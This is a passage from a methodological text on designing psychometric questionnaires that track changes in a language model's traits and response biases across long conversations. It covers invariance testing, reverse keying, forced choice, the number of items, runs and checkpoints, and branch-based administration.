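A step fails if the fit gets clearly worse, and a common limit is a drop of 0.010 in the comparative fit index. *Psychometric Qualities of the Educational Identity Processes Scale (EIPS)* explains that passing the second step lets researchers study how scores relate to other measures over time. Tracking a trajectory involves comparing average scores between occasions, which requires passing the third step.

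*Longitudinal measurement invariance of the international spinal cord injury quality of life* gives an example with 218 patients and three occasions. The fit index was 0.991 with equal loadings required, but fell to 0.964 when equal intercepts were required too. The cause was one item, about satisfaction with physical health, on the first occasion. Letting that intercept differ raised the index to 0.987. This is called partial invariance, and the occasions are then compared using the other items. *Measurement bias detection with Kronecker product restricted models for multivariate longitudinal data* applied the same approach to 13 occasions, freeing one constraint at a time, and found three cases of bias.

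To run such a test on a language model, researchers would treat each conversation as a respondent and need many different conversations, not just many runs from one transcript.

The third step can also miss a change in how the model uses the scale. If every item is forward-keyed with an equal loading and the model starts to pick higher numbers on all of them, the factor model treats the shift as a rise in ξ. The questionnaire can then pass every invariance test even though ξ hasn't changed. Reverse-keyed items help detect the shift because they have negative loadings. A rise in ξ should lower their scores, so the factor model fits worse if their scores rise along with the others.

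A researcher with too few conversations to fit a factor model can still compare how much each item changed. Suppose that, after flipping, three items rise by 0.1 points and the fourth by 0.9. The score rises by 0.3 with the fourth item and by 0.1 without it. The fourth item may have changed meaning, or it may have picked up a real change in one behaviour, so the next step is to read the replies. If the replies show no such change, the researcher can leave the item out at every checkpoint and report the trajectories with and without it. Dropping the item only at the later checkpoint would create a false change in the score.

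Another check is to store one reply and, at every checkpoint, ask the model to rate it on the same item in a branch of the conversation. Because the reply stays the same, a change in its rating from 2 to 4 means the model has started to read the item or use the scale differently. This check comes from design reasoning and has not been tested on models in long conversations.

### The costs of reverse keying

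Some researchers think reverse-keyed items do more harm than good. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) argue in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* that these items are probably never a good way to deal with response bias in people. They found no evidence that the ten reversed items in a fatigue questionnaire prevented such bias among the 700 people who filled it in.

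Part of the trouble with negatively worded items is that people misread them. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommends using them sparingly and warns against simply adding "not" to a statement. It also notes that they can form a false second factor.

If a model misreads reverse-keyed items more often as a conversation grows, the trait estimate moves towards the midpoint. Suppose its true level is 4 and it has no bias, so F is 4 and R is 2. If it later answers a quarter of the reverse-keyed items as though they were forward-keyed, R rises to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The trait estimate falls to 3.75 and the bias estimate rises to 0.25, although the model's actual trait level and bias haven't changed. Statistical correction may not fix this. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* tested one popular method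 and found that it didn't recover people's true scores.

Leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation changed the correlations between F and R by at most 0.08, so negation doesn't explain Meyer and colleagues' results. Negation is still worth avoiding. For example, "At least two of my last three replies ended without any caveat" could become "At least two of my last three replies ended with the answer itself." This is easier to read, but it is a less exact opposite of ending with a caveat, because a reply can also end with a question.

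Imperfect opposites are a problem because the estimates assume that the trait shifts answers to both kinds of item by equal amounts. If the last three replies contained no advice, a model could truthfully disagree both that it added warnings to its advice and that it gave advice freely. Answering 1 to both would give a bias estimate of −2, even though both answers were accurate. The "did not arise" option prevents this.

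The ends of the scale cause a similar error. If F is already 4.9 and the bias grows by 0.3, F can rise by only 0.1 while R rises by the full 0.3. The trait estimate then falls by 0.1 even though the trait has not changed.

These problems are reasons to test reverse-keyed items in a pilot, but even flawed items provide information that a forward-only scale lacks. The researcher should plot F and R separately at every checkpoint so that readers can see whether the two moved in the same direction.

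### Reversing the response scale

A researcher can also keep the statements as they are and reverse the answer scale on half the items, so that 1 means "strongly agree" on those items and "strongly disagree" on the rest. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale on every item made little difference to the pattern in alpha. They suggest reversing it on only half the items, but say this is untested.

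This would separate a preference for high numbers from the trait. It wouldn't remove a preference for the word "agree", because a model with that preference would find the word at either end. Combining both kinds of reversal deals with both preferences. If g is the lean towards agreement and h is the lean towards high numbers, the scores after recoding, so that higher always means more of the trait, are:

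| Item | 5 means "strongly agree" | 1 means "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | θ + g + h | θ + g − h |
| Reverse-keyed | θ − g − h | θ − g + h |

The average of all four is θ. People find mixed response scales confusing, but with a model the researcher can ask each version in its own branch, so that answers on different scales never appear together. This requires twice as many questions.

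### Using neutral items or many stimuli

A researcher can also estimate the bias from an item with no content, without reversing any items. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a method from Zhao and colleagues (2021), who measured how likely a model was to give each answer to an empty input and divided the probabilities of its answers to real inputs by those values. For example, if a model says "yes" 80% of the time to both a meaningless statement and a real one, the corrected probability of "yes" to the real one is 50%. Repeating the empty item at each checkpoint would show whether the bias was drifting. But a model may treat a meaningless statement differently from a real one, and Zhao and colleagues developed the method for classification tasks, not questionnaires.

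*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) instead used a large number of stimuli, with ten AI models rating more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality. A statistical model split each rating into the consensus about the word, the AI model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to that word, and noise. These word-specific responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. With checkpoints in place of AI models, the same analysis could separate a shift across all words from changes in particular words. It can't show whether a shift across all words is bias in how the model uses the scale, because a model that really judged everything more harshly would produce the same shift.

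### Forced choice

Balanced keying doesn't remove the effect of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that people approve of. A model with this tendency agrees that it checks its claims and disagrees that it states guesses as facts. It answers forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, as a careful model would, so the tendency biases the trait estimate.

Forced choice addresses this by making the model choose between two statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had two models rate the desirability of 98 personality statements from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to build 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with a desirability gap of at most 0.18 points within each pair. The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale which statement in a pair is more accurate.

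Nine models answered as 50 personas, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted the scores significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. However, the scores from matched pairs reflected the assigned personas less closely. Most correlations still stayed at 0.50 or above, and part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

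Simple scoring of forced choices is unsuitable for tracking change. Suppose ten pairs each set a statement about caution against one about warmth, and the model chooses caution six times. It scores 6 for caution and 4 for warmth, and the two scores always add up to ten. If the model becomes more cautious and warmer by the same amount, the scores stay the same.

Okada and colleagues instead used a Thurstonian model, which gives each statement a strength equal to its loading times the trait level. The answer to a pair depends on

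(strength of right statement − strength of left statement) ÷ √2

A general lean towards agreement adds equally to the strengths of both statements in a pair, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. An equal rise in both traits also cancels out if both statements are forward-keyed with equal loadings. If one statement is reverse-keyed, its loading is negative, so the subtraction adds the two rises together and the change is visible. A tracking instrument therefore needs some pairs with mixed keying, although these are harder to match for desirability.

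Forced choice can introduce its own bias, such as a preference for the statement on the left. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning from survey research that the format "may substitute one type of response effect for another". Researchers could cancel a constant preference for one side by asking each pair in two branches, with the statements swapped, and averaging the answers.

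## Choosing the number of items, repetitions and checkpoints

Reverse-keyed items, paired statements and mixed response scales all make a questionnaire longer. One conversation takes k × r × n answers, where k is the number of items in the questionnaire, r is the number of times each item is run at a checkpoint, and n is the number of checkpoints. Items, runs and checkpoints reduce different kinds of error, so how a researcher divides the answers among them matters as much as the total.

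### What more items add

Short questionnaires have coarse scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average of k items answered once moves in steps of 1/k, which is 0.25 points for four items and 0.01 for 100. *Score interpretation thresholds* gives the same calculation for a thyroid cancer questionnaire with four options per item and scores from 0 to 100. The smallest possible change in a patient's score is 33 points on a one-item scale and 17 points on a two-item scale. With a language model, averaging several runs also makes the steps finer, but only if the answers vary between runs.

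More items also let a researcher cover more kinds of behaviour and score each kind on its own subscale. Each subscale needs enough items, and 100 items split evenly over five subscales leave only 20 for each.

The main benefit of using many items for tracking is that quirks of single items average out. If the answer to one item rises by 0.8 points only because the model has started to interpret it differently, the average score rises by 0.2 points with four items but by only 0.02 with 40.

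The formula for standardized alpha, k·r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r̄), also predicts how reliability grows with length, and in that use it is called the Spearman-Brown formula. A researcher can use the alpha of an existing scale to find r̄, the average correlation between items, and then predict the alpha of a shorter or longer one. Contreras's Verbosity scale has 19 items and an alpha of 0.94, so r̄ = 0.94 ÷ (19 − 18 × 0.94), or about 0.45. The formula then gives:

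| Items | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 19 | 0.94 |
| 38 | 0.97 |

The first five items account for most of the predicted reliability, and doubling the scale from 19 to 38 items adds only 0.03. The prediction is for five typical items, so the five best would be more reliable. It also assumes parallel items, meaning items that measure the same thing equally well. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) notes that researchers often drop this requirement when they treat items as random draws from a larger pool, but cautions that the reasoning may fail if the items aren't parallel.

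All these figures concern how reliably a scale ranks models. The correlation of 0.45 comes from differences between 25 models, and response bias may have inflated it. Predicting how reliably a scale measures change requires the correlation between the items' changes within conversations. If that correlation were only 0.10, 19 items would have a reliability of 0.68 and five items 0.36. Nobody has published this correlation for Contreras's items. In people, it isn't always low. *The modified German subjective vitality scale (SVS-GM)* cites a diary study in which three items about feeling lively had a reliability of 0.97 for differences between people and 0.93 for changes within a person.

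### The smallest detectable change

The smallest detectable change is 1.96 × √2 × the standard error of one score. When nothing has changed, 95% of differences between two scores fall within it, so it can show whether a rise of 0.2 points is larger than the error. Reliability can't show this because it has no units.

In the study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4's baseline state-anxiety scores had an SD of 3.96, so the smallest detectable change between two single administrations was about 11 points. Averaging five administrations at each checkpoint divides the standard error by √5, which lowers the smallest detectable change to about 5 points.

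An SD from five values is very rough. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 2.4 to 11.4, so the smallest detectable change for single administrations could be from 7 to 32 points. Ben-Zion and colleagues also administered the questionnaire five times after each distressing text, and those SDs ranged from 1.79 to 3.94. Pooling all six sets gives an SD of about 3.05 and a smallest detectable change of 8.5 points. Pooling assumes the error is the same in every condition, which is doubtful because answers near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

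GPT-4 ran with token sampling randomness turned off, but the answer options appeared in random order, so the SD of 3.96 probably reflects option order more than token sampling. Using the same option orders at both checkpoints should cancel part of this error.

De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, prefer to estimate the error from repeated tests of people whose condition is stable, because alpha comes from a single occasion and can't show how scores vary over time. A researcher can do the equivalent with a language model by giving the questionnaire twice from exactly the same context, but this leaves out one source of error. The transcript changes between turn 10 and turn 40, and answers to single items may shift for reasons unrelated to the state being measured. An error estimate from repeated runs at one checkpoint is therefore too small.

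The threshold also does little to prevent missed changes. If the true change equals the smallest detectable change, the measured difference will exceed the threshold only about half the time. The true change has to be about 1.4 times the threshold to be detected four times out of five.

A detectable change may still be too small to matter. De Vet and colleagues define the minimally important change as the smallest change that patients or clinicians consider important. They recommend estimating it from an outside judgement instead of from the spread of the scores. For a language model, the minimally important change could be the average difference in score between replies that human readers call "about the same" and replies they call "noticeably more cautious".

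### Why more runs can't replace more items

A model's answer to one item at one checkpoint has four parts: the item's usual level, the state that the whole scale measures, a shift peculiar to that item at that checkpoint, and random variation in the run. If the same items appear at both checkpoints, their usual levels cancel out. Let v be the variance of the item-specific shifts and e the variance of the run noise. The error variance of the change between two checkpoints is then

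2(v/k + e/(kr))

and the smallest detectable change is 1.96 times the square root of this. More items reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second.

The table uses invented values of v = 0.10 and e = 0.25 on a five-point scale.

| Items | Runs | Answers per checkpoint | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.18 |
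| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.09 |

For ten items with 30 runs each, the error variance is 2(0.10/10 + 0.25/300) = 0.0217, whose square root is 0.147, so the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × 0.147 = 0.29. With 100 items and three runs each, the same 300 answers can detect a change of 0.12. With only ten items, no number of runs can bring the smallest detectable change below 0.28. Asking 100 items once each takes a third of the 300 answers and can detect a change of about 0.16.

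These results apply to the score for the whole set of items. If the 100 items form five subscales of 20, three runs can detect a change of 0.27 points on each subscale. Contreras's scales have 10 to 29 items. If the invented values held for them, three runs could detect a change of 0.38 points on the shortest scale and 0.22 points on the longest.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for models. Drawing new answers reveals the noise in a model's predictions, but can't reduce the noise from having chosen these questions instead of equally good ones. The second kind doesn't matter to someone who cares only about these specific questions. Similarly, a researcher studying ten particular behaviours can treat each item's own shift as a real result, and more runs help. The shifts become error when the researcher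 uses the ten items to draw conclusions about caution in general.

### What more checkpoints add

When a score changes steadily, checkpoints in the middle of a conversation help to estimate the total change. The usual method fits a straight line through all the scores and reads off the difference between its two ends. If s² is the error variance of one checkpoint's score and the n checkpoints are equally spaced, the error variance of the fitted change is

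s² × 12(n − 1) ÷ (n(n + 1))

With 100 items and one run, s² is 0.10/100 + 0.25/100 = 0.0035, which gives these results:

| Checkpoints | Smallest detectable total change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.09 |

A third checkpoint halfway through doesn't make the slope estimate more precise, because the midpoint score has no effect on the slope. Ten checkpoints lower the smallest detectable change from 0.16 to about 0.11, but they require 1,000 answers instead of 200. Running the 100 items five times at each of the two end points would use the same number of answers and detect the same change. The better reason for intermediate checkpoints is therefore to see the shape of the change, such as a sudden drop or a temporary departure.

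The formula assumes that errors at different checkpoints are independent. Run noise probably is, but item-specific shifts may persist. If turn 15 gives the word "warning" a new meaning for the model, the score for an item containing that word may stay high for the rest of the conversation. In the worst case, each item's own shift grows steadily throughout the conversation. The slope of the line then includes these shifts as well as any real change, and the smallest detectable change over ten checkpoints rises from 0.11 to 0.13.

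The formula also assumes that the true change is linear. Suppose the score jumps by 0.30 points and stays there. If the jump falls between the fifth and sixth of ten checkpoints, the fitted line rises by 0.41 points from start to finish, which overstates the change. If it falls between the ninth and tenth, the line rises by only 0.15. If the score rises at the fifth and sixth checkpoints and then returns to its starting level, the fitted line is flat.

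Plotting the scores next to the line usually reveals such a misfit. If a researcher suspects a jump, they can compare the average scores before and after it. With five checkpoints on each side, this comparison can detect a change of 0.07 points, which is smaller than the straight line can detect. This threshold applies only if the researcher chose the dividing point in advance, for example because the user changed the topic there. Ten checkpoints have nine possible dividing points, and searching all of them for the largest difference produces false alarms. A strict correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.77, which raises the threshold in this example to 0.10.

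Comparing every pair of checkpoints causes the same problem. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, so about two will exceed the 95% threshold even if nothing has changed.

### A statistical model for the sources of variation

The calculations so far concern one conversation. A study usually includes many, often with several AI models, and a mixed-effects model can estimate how much each source of variation contributes. It estimates a fixed effect for influences such as an assigned persona, and a variance for those it treats as random draws from a larger population, such as the particular conversations in the study.

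Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used such a model for their three checkpoints:

score = overall mean + persona + model + prompt + conversation + turn + residual

In the self-reports, stable differences between conversations accounted for 5.5% of the variance, the residual for 2.6%, and turn for none. However, the turn term captures only movement that all the conversations share. If half of them had risen by two points and the other half had fallen by two, the turn term would still have been zero, and the movement would have been counted in the residual. The small residual limits how much of this movement there can have been. In the observer ratings, turn explained only 1.3% of the variance even though the high-symptom persona's score fell by 3.5 points, partly because the low-symptom persona's score barely changed and the differences between personas were so large.

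The model also has no term for items, because it describes total scores. Tracking needs a version for single answers, like the one in *Experiencing more meaningful coincidences is associated with more real-life creativity*, which divides diary ratings among people, days, items and their combinations. For language models, the terms would be those below, where a multiplication sign marks an effect that depends on the combination of two or more things.

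| Term | Example | Role in measuring change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model scores higher throughout | Cancels out |
| Conversation | One transcript scores higher throughout | Cancels out |
| Item; conversation × item | One statement gets higher answers throughout | Cancels out if the items stay the same |
| Checkpoint | All conversations rise by turn 40 | The average trajectory |
| Model × checkpoint | One model rises more than the others | Differences between models' trajectories |
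| Conversation × checkpoint | One conversation rises more than the others | Individual trajectories |
| Item × checkpoint | One item rises in all conversations | Error, part of v |
| Conversation × item × checkpoint | One item rises in one conversation | Error, the rest of v |
| Run | The same question gets 4, then 5 | Error, e |

The table also shows when a long questionnaire is unnecessary. Suppose the true change varies between conversations with an SD of 0.4 and the researcher wants only the average over 25 conversations. With 100 items and three runs, the smallest detectable average change is 0.16. With ten items and one run, it is 0.19, using a thirtieth of the answers. The gap is small because differences between conversations add far more uncertainty to the average than errors in measuring each one. More conversations would lower both figures.

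This works only if each conversation shifts different items. If an item shifts the same way in every conversation, adding conversations doesn't average that shift out. If all of v came from such shifts, the smallest detectable average change would be 0.18 with the 100 items and 0.33 with the ten.

### Finding v and e in a pilot

A pilot study can estimate both variances if it includes repeated runs. If a model answers each item only once at each checkpoint, item-specific shifts can't be distinguished from run noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) had this problem with automated essay scores. It had only one score for each combination of writer, task and scoring method, so the analysis couldn't separate the interaction among all three from error.

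With at least two runs, a simple calculation is enough. Suppose a model answers 20 items at two checkpoints, five times each.

1. Calculate the variance of the five answers to each item at each checkpoint, then average these variances. This is e, say 0.25.
2. Average the five answers to each item, and subtract the average at the earlier checkpoint from the average at the later one. This gives 20 differences.
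3. Calculate the variance of the 20 differences, say 0.30. On average it equals 2(v + e/r).
4. Solve for v, which is 0.30/2 − 0.25/5 = 0.10.

A real change that moves all the items equally adds the same amount to each difference, so it doesn't affect their variance. If some items respond more strongly than others, the extra spread increases v. Before calculating v, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed items so that all the differences are in the direction of the trait. A growing response bias then moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions and inflates v, which is a reason to calculate v separately for each kind.

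The estimate can be negative. If the variance of the differences were 0.08, v would be 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. The essay-scoring study followed the usual convention of setting negative estimates to zero. A zero obtained this way means that the pilot was too small or too noisy to detect shifts in the items, not that the items never shift.

Even 20 items give only a rough estimate of v. The 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.04 to 0.27, so the smallest detectable change for 100 items and three runs could be between 0.10 and 0.16. Averaging over several pilot conversations narrows the interval, especially if they differ in topic. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise estimates from small samples can be. Its safety ranking of five models had an estimated reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

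That study also projected the reliability of a larger design, a step called a decision study. Going from four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software setups around a model) to 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimated reliability to only 0.51. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, uses the same technique to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. For tracking, a researcher puts the pilot's v and e into the formula for a change and compares the results for different values of k and r.

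No one has published values of v for a model-specific instrument within a conversation. Human data suggest it can be large. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) analysed opinions that students gave on several occasions. Among White students, the interaction of person, occasion and item accounted for 41% of the variance, and the occasions themselves for 1.5%. When people answer each question once per occasion, this share also includes random error, so 41% is an upper limit on item-specific shifts.

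### The case for short instruments

According to the formula, more items are always better, but this assumes that each new item shifts independently of the others, which is probably untrue of paraphrases. Suppose 100 items consist of ten ideas with ten paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of one idea always shift together. With three runs of each item, the smallest detectable change is 0.29, the same as for ten items with 30 runs each. If the paraphrases share half the variance of their shifts, the smallest detectable change is 0.22. A shorter questionnaire on 30 different situations, with ten runs of each, could detect a change of 0.18.

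Cost is a second reason. In an ordinary chatbot test, an item is a few dozen tokens, but in a branch each question comes with the whole transcript. With 100 items, three runs, ten checkpoints and 50 conversations, a study needs 150,000 answers. If the transcript averages 20,000 tokens, the model has to process three billion input tokens. Many services charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost.

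Researchers already make such trade-offs. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models personality questionnaires, sometimes making a separate call for each item. The researchers used five runs in their main experiments but three when they varied how much text the model saw, because that created many more combinations. They avoided repeating the most demanding versions of a 300-item questionnaire and based their main analysis on a 60-item one.

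Items whose scores never change, like many in the eating-disorder simulations by Haase and colleagues, also use up calls without adding information. In Contreras's whole pool, only four items had averages that differed by less than half a point across the 25 models, and all four later dropped out because of low loadings. His pool was new and the models had no assigned persona, so a pilot with personas may find many more such items.

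A mixed design keeps much of the benefit of a long questionnaire while asking fewer questions. The researcher gives all 100 items at the start, middle and end, and a fixed subset of 30 at the checkpoints in between. The subset is scored at every checkpoint, so its scores form one continuous trajectory, and the full set gives a more precise estimate of the total change. Plotting the 30-item and 100-item averages as a single line can create false jumps, because the two averages can differ at the same moment.

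### Scoring from answer probabilities

Some services report the probability of each possible next token. A researcher can then calculate the average answer directly instead of estimating it from many runs:

expected answer = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

where p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five options, rescaled to add up to 1. If a model gives option 3 a probability of 10%, option 4 60% and option 5 30%, the expected answer is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

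Contreras compared this method with the average of 30 runs. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.999 on average, but only seven of his 25 models returned the probabilities. For those seven, one call per item would have given nearly the same scores as 30 calls.

Probability scoring removes the run noise, e, but leaves v unchanged. With v = 0.10, the smallest detectable change is 0.09 for 100 items and 0.28 for ten, the same as with unlimited runs. Probability scoring also reveals small changes near the end of the scale that 20 runs would probably miss.

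Rescaling the probabilities of the five options can hide a change in their total. For example, the total might fall from 95% at turn 10 to 40% at turn 40 because the model has become likely to start its reply with an objection, yet the expected answer could be 4.2 both times. The researcher should therefore also record the total before rescaling.

The method is less suitable for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probabilities then depend on the reasoning in that particular run, and another run might produce different reasoning and a different answer, so averaging over several runs is still necessary.

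### Rotating forms and adaptive selection

Parallel forms are versions of a questionnaire that use different items to measure the same thing equally well. Human testing programmes rotate them so that people can't improve by remembering the questions. This reason doesn't apply when each questionnaire is given in a discarded branch of the conversation, because the model has no earlier questionnaire to remember. Rotation can still spread a large item pool over many checkpoints while keeping each questionnaire short.

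The price is that the items' usual levels no longer cancel out. If u is the variance of those levels and each checkpoint uses new items, the error variance of a change becomes

2((u + v)/k + e/(kr))

Using different items at each checkpoint, instead of repeating the same ones, raises the smallest detectable change from 0.16 to 0.26 when u = 0.50, v = 0.10 and e = 0.25, with 100 items and one run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends paired comparisons for a similar reason, because comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the noise from the choice of questions and can reveal differences several times smaller.

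A researcher who needs several forms can reduce this loss by giving all of them at the same early checkpoint, each in a separate branch. If form B scores 0.2 points higher than form A there, subtracting 0.2 from later form B scores makes the two comparable, as long as the gap stays constant. The researcher can also vary the order of the forms between conversations. If equal numbers of conversations use the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, constant differences between forms cancel out of the average trajectory, but they remain in each individual trajectory.

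Adaptive item selection shortens a test by choosing each question according to the answers so far. A program estimates the subject's level, picks the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Truong and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the number of items needed when the subject's level is fixed. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, about 31 adaptively chosen items were enough for a reliability of 0.95, while random selection hadn't reached it after 50. A reading test for people needed 75 adaptive items instead of 125 random ones to reach a reliability of 0.9. The item pool has to be varied, because adaptive selection worked less well on AIR-Bench when the program could use only 1% of the items.

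These savings may not carry over to tracking. The program needs advance estimates of how each item behaves, which require answers from many respondents, and it relies on the items behaving the same way at turn 40 as at turn 5. It also tends to pick different items when the estimated level changes. A difference between checkpoints may then come partly from the change of items, as with rotating forms.

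Each pair of scores also has its own threshold for a change. *A Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests*, a study of knee-replacement patients, calculated it as 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. With standard errors of 0.05 and 0.08, the threshold is 0.18 points. In an adaptive test, these standard errors are usually calculated from the assumed behaviour of the items, so they leave out item-specific shifts during the conversation.

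It is safer to run the method once, on the pilot data. The researcher picks the items that are most informative over the range of scores the conversations produce, then gives this fixed short form at every checkpoint.

### A procedure for choosing the three numbers

The steps below are based on the formulas above, but no study has tested them on a long conversation. The running example uses one subscale for caution, with v = 0.10 and e = 0.25 as before.

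1. **Decide whose change matters.** For the average over many conversations, the number of conversations comes first and a short questionnaire may be enough. For the trajectory of a single conversation, continue with the steps below.

2. **Set the smallest change worth detecting.** It should correspond to a difference that readers notice in the replies. In the example it is 0.20 points on the caution subscale.

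3. **Choose the checkpoints from the expected shape.** A steady decline needs few, while a brief departure needs checkpoints closer together than the time it lasts. Known events, such as a change of topic, need one just before and one just after. The example uses eight.

4. **Run a pilot.** Give all the candidate items at two or more checkpoints, with about five runs each, in several conversations on different topics. Some should be written to raise the behaviour and some to lower it. Remove items that never move, then calculate v and e for each subscale.

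5. **Calculate the number of items for different numbers of runs.** For a smallest detectable change of Δ, the formula is k = 2 × 1.96² × (v + e/r) ÷ Δ². Rounding up to an even number, so that half the items can be reverse-keyed, gives:

| Runs | Items needed | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 44 | 88 |
| 3 | 36 | 108 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 |

Running each item once always takes the fewest answers to reach a given precision, because extra runs repeat the same item-specific shifts. More runs make sense when good items are scarce. If a researcher can write only 36 distinct items about caution, running each one three times is better than adding 32 paraphrases. Detecting a true change of 0.20 four times out of five, instead of half the time, takes twice as many items.

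6. **Check the total.** With 30 conversations and eight checkpoints, 68 items with one run take 16,320 answers, and 36 items with three runs take 25,920. If that is too many, the researcher can use a fixed subset of items at the middle checkpoints or accept a larger Δ. Reducing the questionnaire to ten items and adding runs would cost more than it saves, since even unlimited runs would leave the smallest detectable change at 0.28.

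7. **Test the threshold on new conversations.** Choose some in which human readers see no change in the model's caution, and compare the scores at the first and last checkpoints. About one comparison in 20 should exceed 0.20. If many more do, the pilot underestimated v, or the scores are registering something that the readers don't see.

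## Giving the questionnaire during a conversation without disturbing it

The calculations above assume that answers are independent. Whether they are depends on how the researcher asks the questions, because an earlier answer can affect a later one only if it stays in the context.

### Three places to ask

A researcher can ask the items inside the live conversation, as ordinary messages. Each questionnaire then stays in the context, so with 100 items and ten checkpoints, the last checkpoint comes after 900 earlier questions and answers. The scores might stay steady only because the model repeats its earlier answers, and the conversation may become one about questionnaires. This procedure makes sense mainly when the researcher can't copy the conversation.

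Asking all the items in one branch protects the conversation, but answers can still influence each other within a checkpoint. If the items come one per message, the model sees all its earlier answers before giving the next one. If they come in a single message, it also reads the later items before answering the first. The single message takes by far the least compute, because the model reads the transcript only once.

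The third procedure gives each item its own branch, so no answer can affect another, but the model must reread the whole transcript for every item. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) used it in *Stick to your Role!* to measure the values that models expressed after short conversations about jokes, chess and other topics. They added each of the 40 items of a values questionnaire to the end of its own copy of the conversation. With five topics, five repetitions and 50 personas, the 40 items required 50,000 queries per model.

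Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, applied the same idea to conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, including the empty start, and placed every test question after each of the ten versions. For a conversation of 100 rounds, the cuts fall after rounds 0, 11, 22 and so on up to 100. The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model. Big Five scores moved away from those of the assigned persona and towards those of the same model without a persona, especially when the user asked for help with tasks.

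### What a branch doesn't protect

A branch keeps the question out of the conversation, but the model still reads the question before it answers. Martorell and Bianchi measured how reading it affects the states their probes track. They compared probe scores at the start of the answer to a rating question with scores at the start of the model's next ordinary reply in the conversation that continued without the question. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply, which doesn't mention feelings, moved the scores just as far.

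The results suggest that asking a rating question shifts the probe scores by an amount that varies between checkpoints, so the shift would not cancel out of a trajectory. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when a rating question replaced the user's next message. A constant shift would not have lowered the correlation.

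The ratings also matched the probe's reading after the question better than its reading before it. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive association, the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in ratings when Martorell and Bianchi read it after the question, but only 2.0% when they read it over the preceding reply. A self-report from a branch may therefore reflect the model's state while answering the questionnaire more than its state during the conversation. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently, but within the range tested, larger models' ratings didn't match the earlier state any better.

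### Earlier answers and the order of the items

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI conference, 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on what happens when items share a context. Their test suite, PERSIST, uses the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main experiment, they asked the items one after another and kept the earlier questions and answers in the context. They repeated this in 250 random orders at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token.

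Answers to the same item had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale even in the models known to have more than 400 billion parameters, which were Llama 3.1 405B and two DeepSeek models. Larger models generally varied less, but their average answers were also closer to the ends of the scale, which leaves less room for variation.

The paper's abstract gives a total of 25 open-source models, but its methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models. Six of the 29 were used only to compare answers with and without written reasoning. The tests of paraphrasing and conversation history, broken down by model size, cover the other 23, of which 19 have fewer than 50 billion parameters.

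Tosato and colleagues point out that order had an effect only because earlier answers stayed in the context. If each item had its own branch, the model would read the same text in any order. The variation between orders is therefore a drawback of asking items together.

The effect on a total score depends on whether the items shift together. If each item shifts independently with an SD of 0.3, the average of 100 items has an SD of only 0.03, and the smallest detectable change is 0.08 points. If an early answer shifts all the others in the same direction, the average still has an SD of 0.3, the smallest detectable change is 0.83 points, and adding items would not reduce it. Using the same order at every checkpoint removes part of the error, but a different first answer at turn 40 can still shift the rest.

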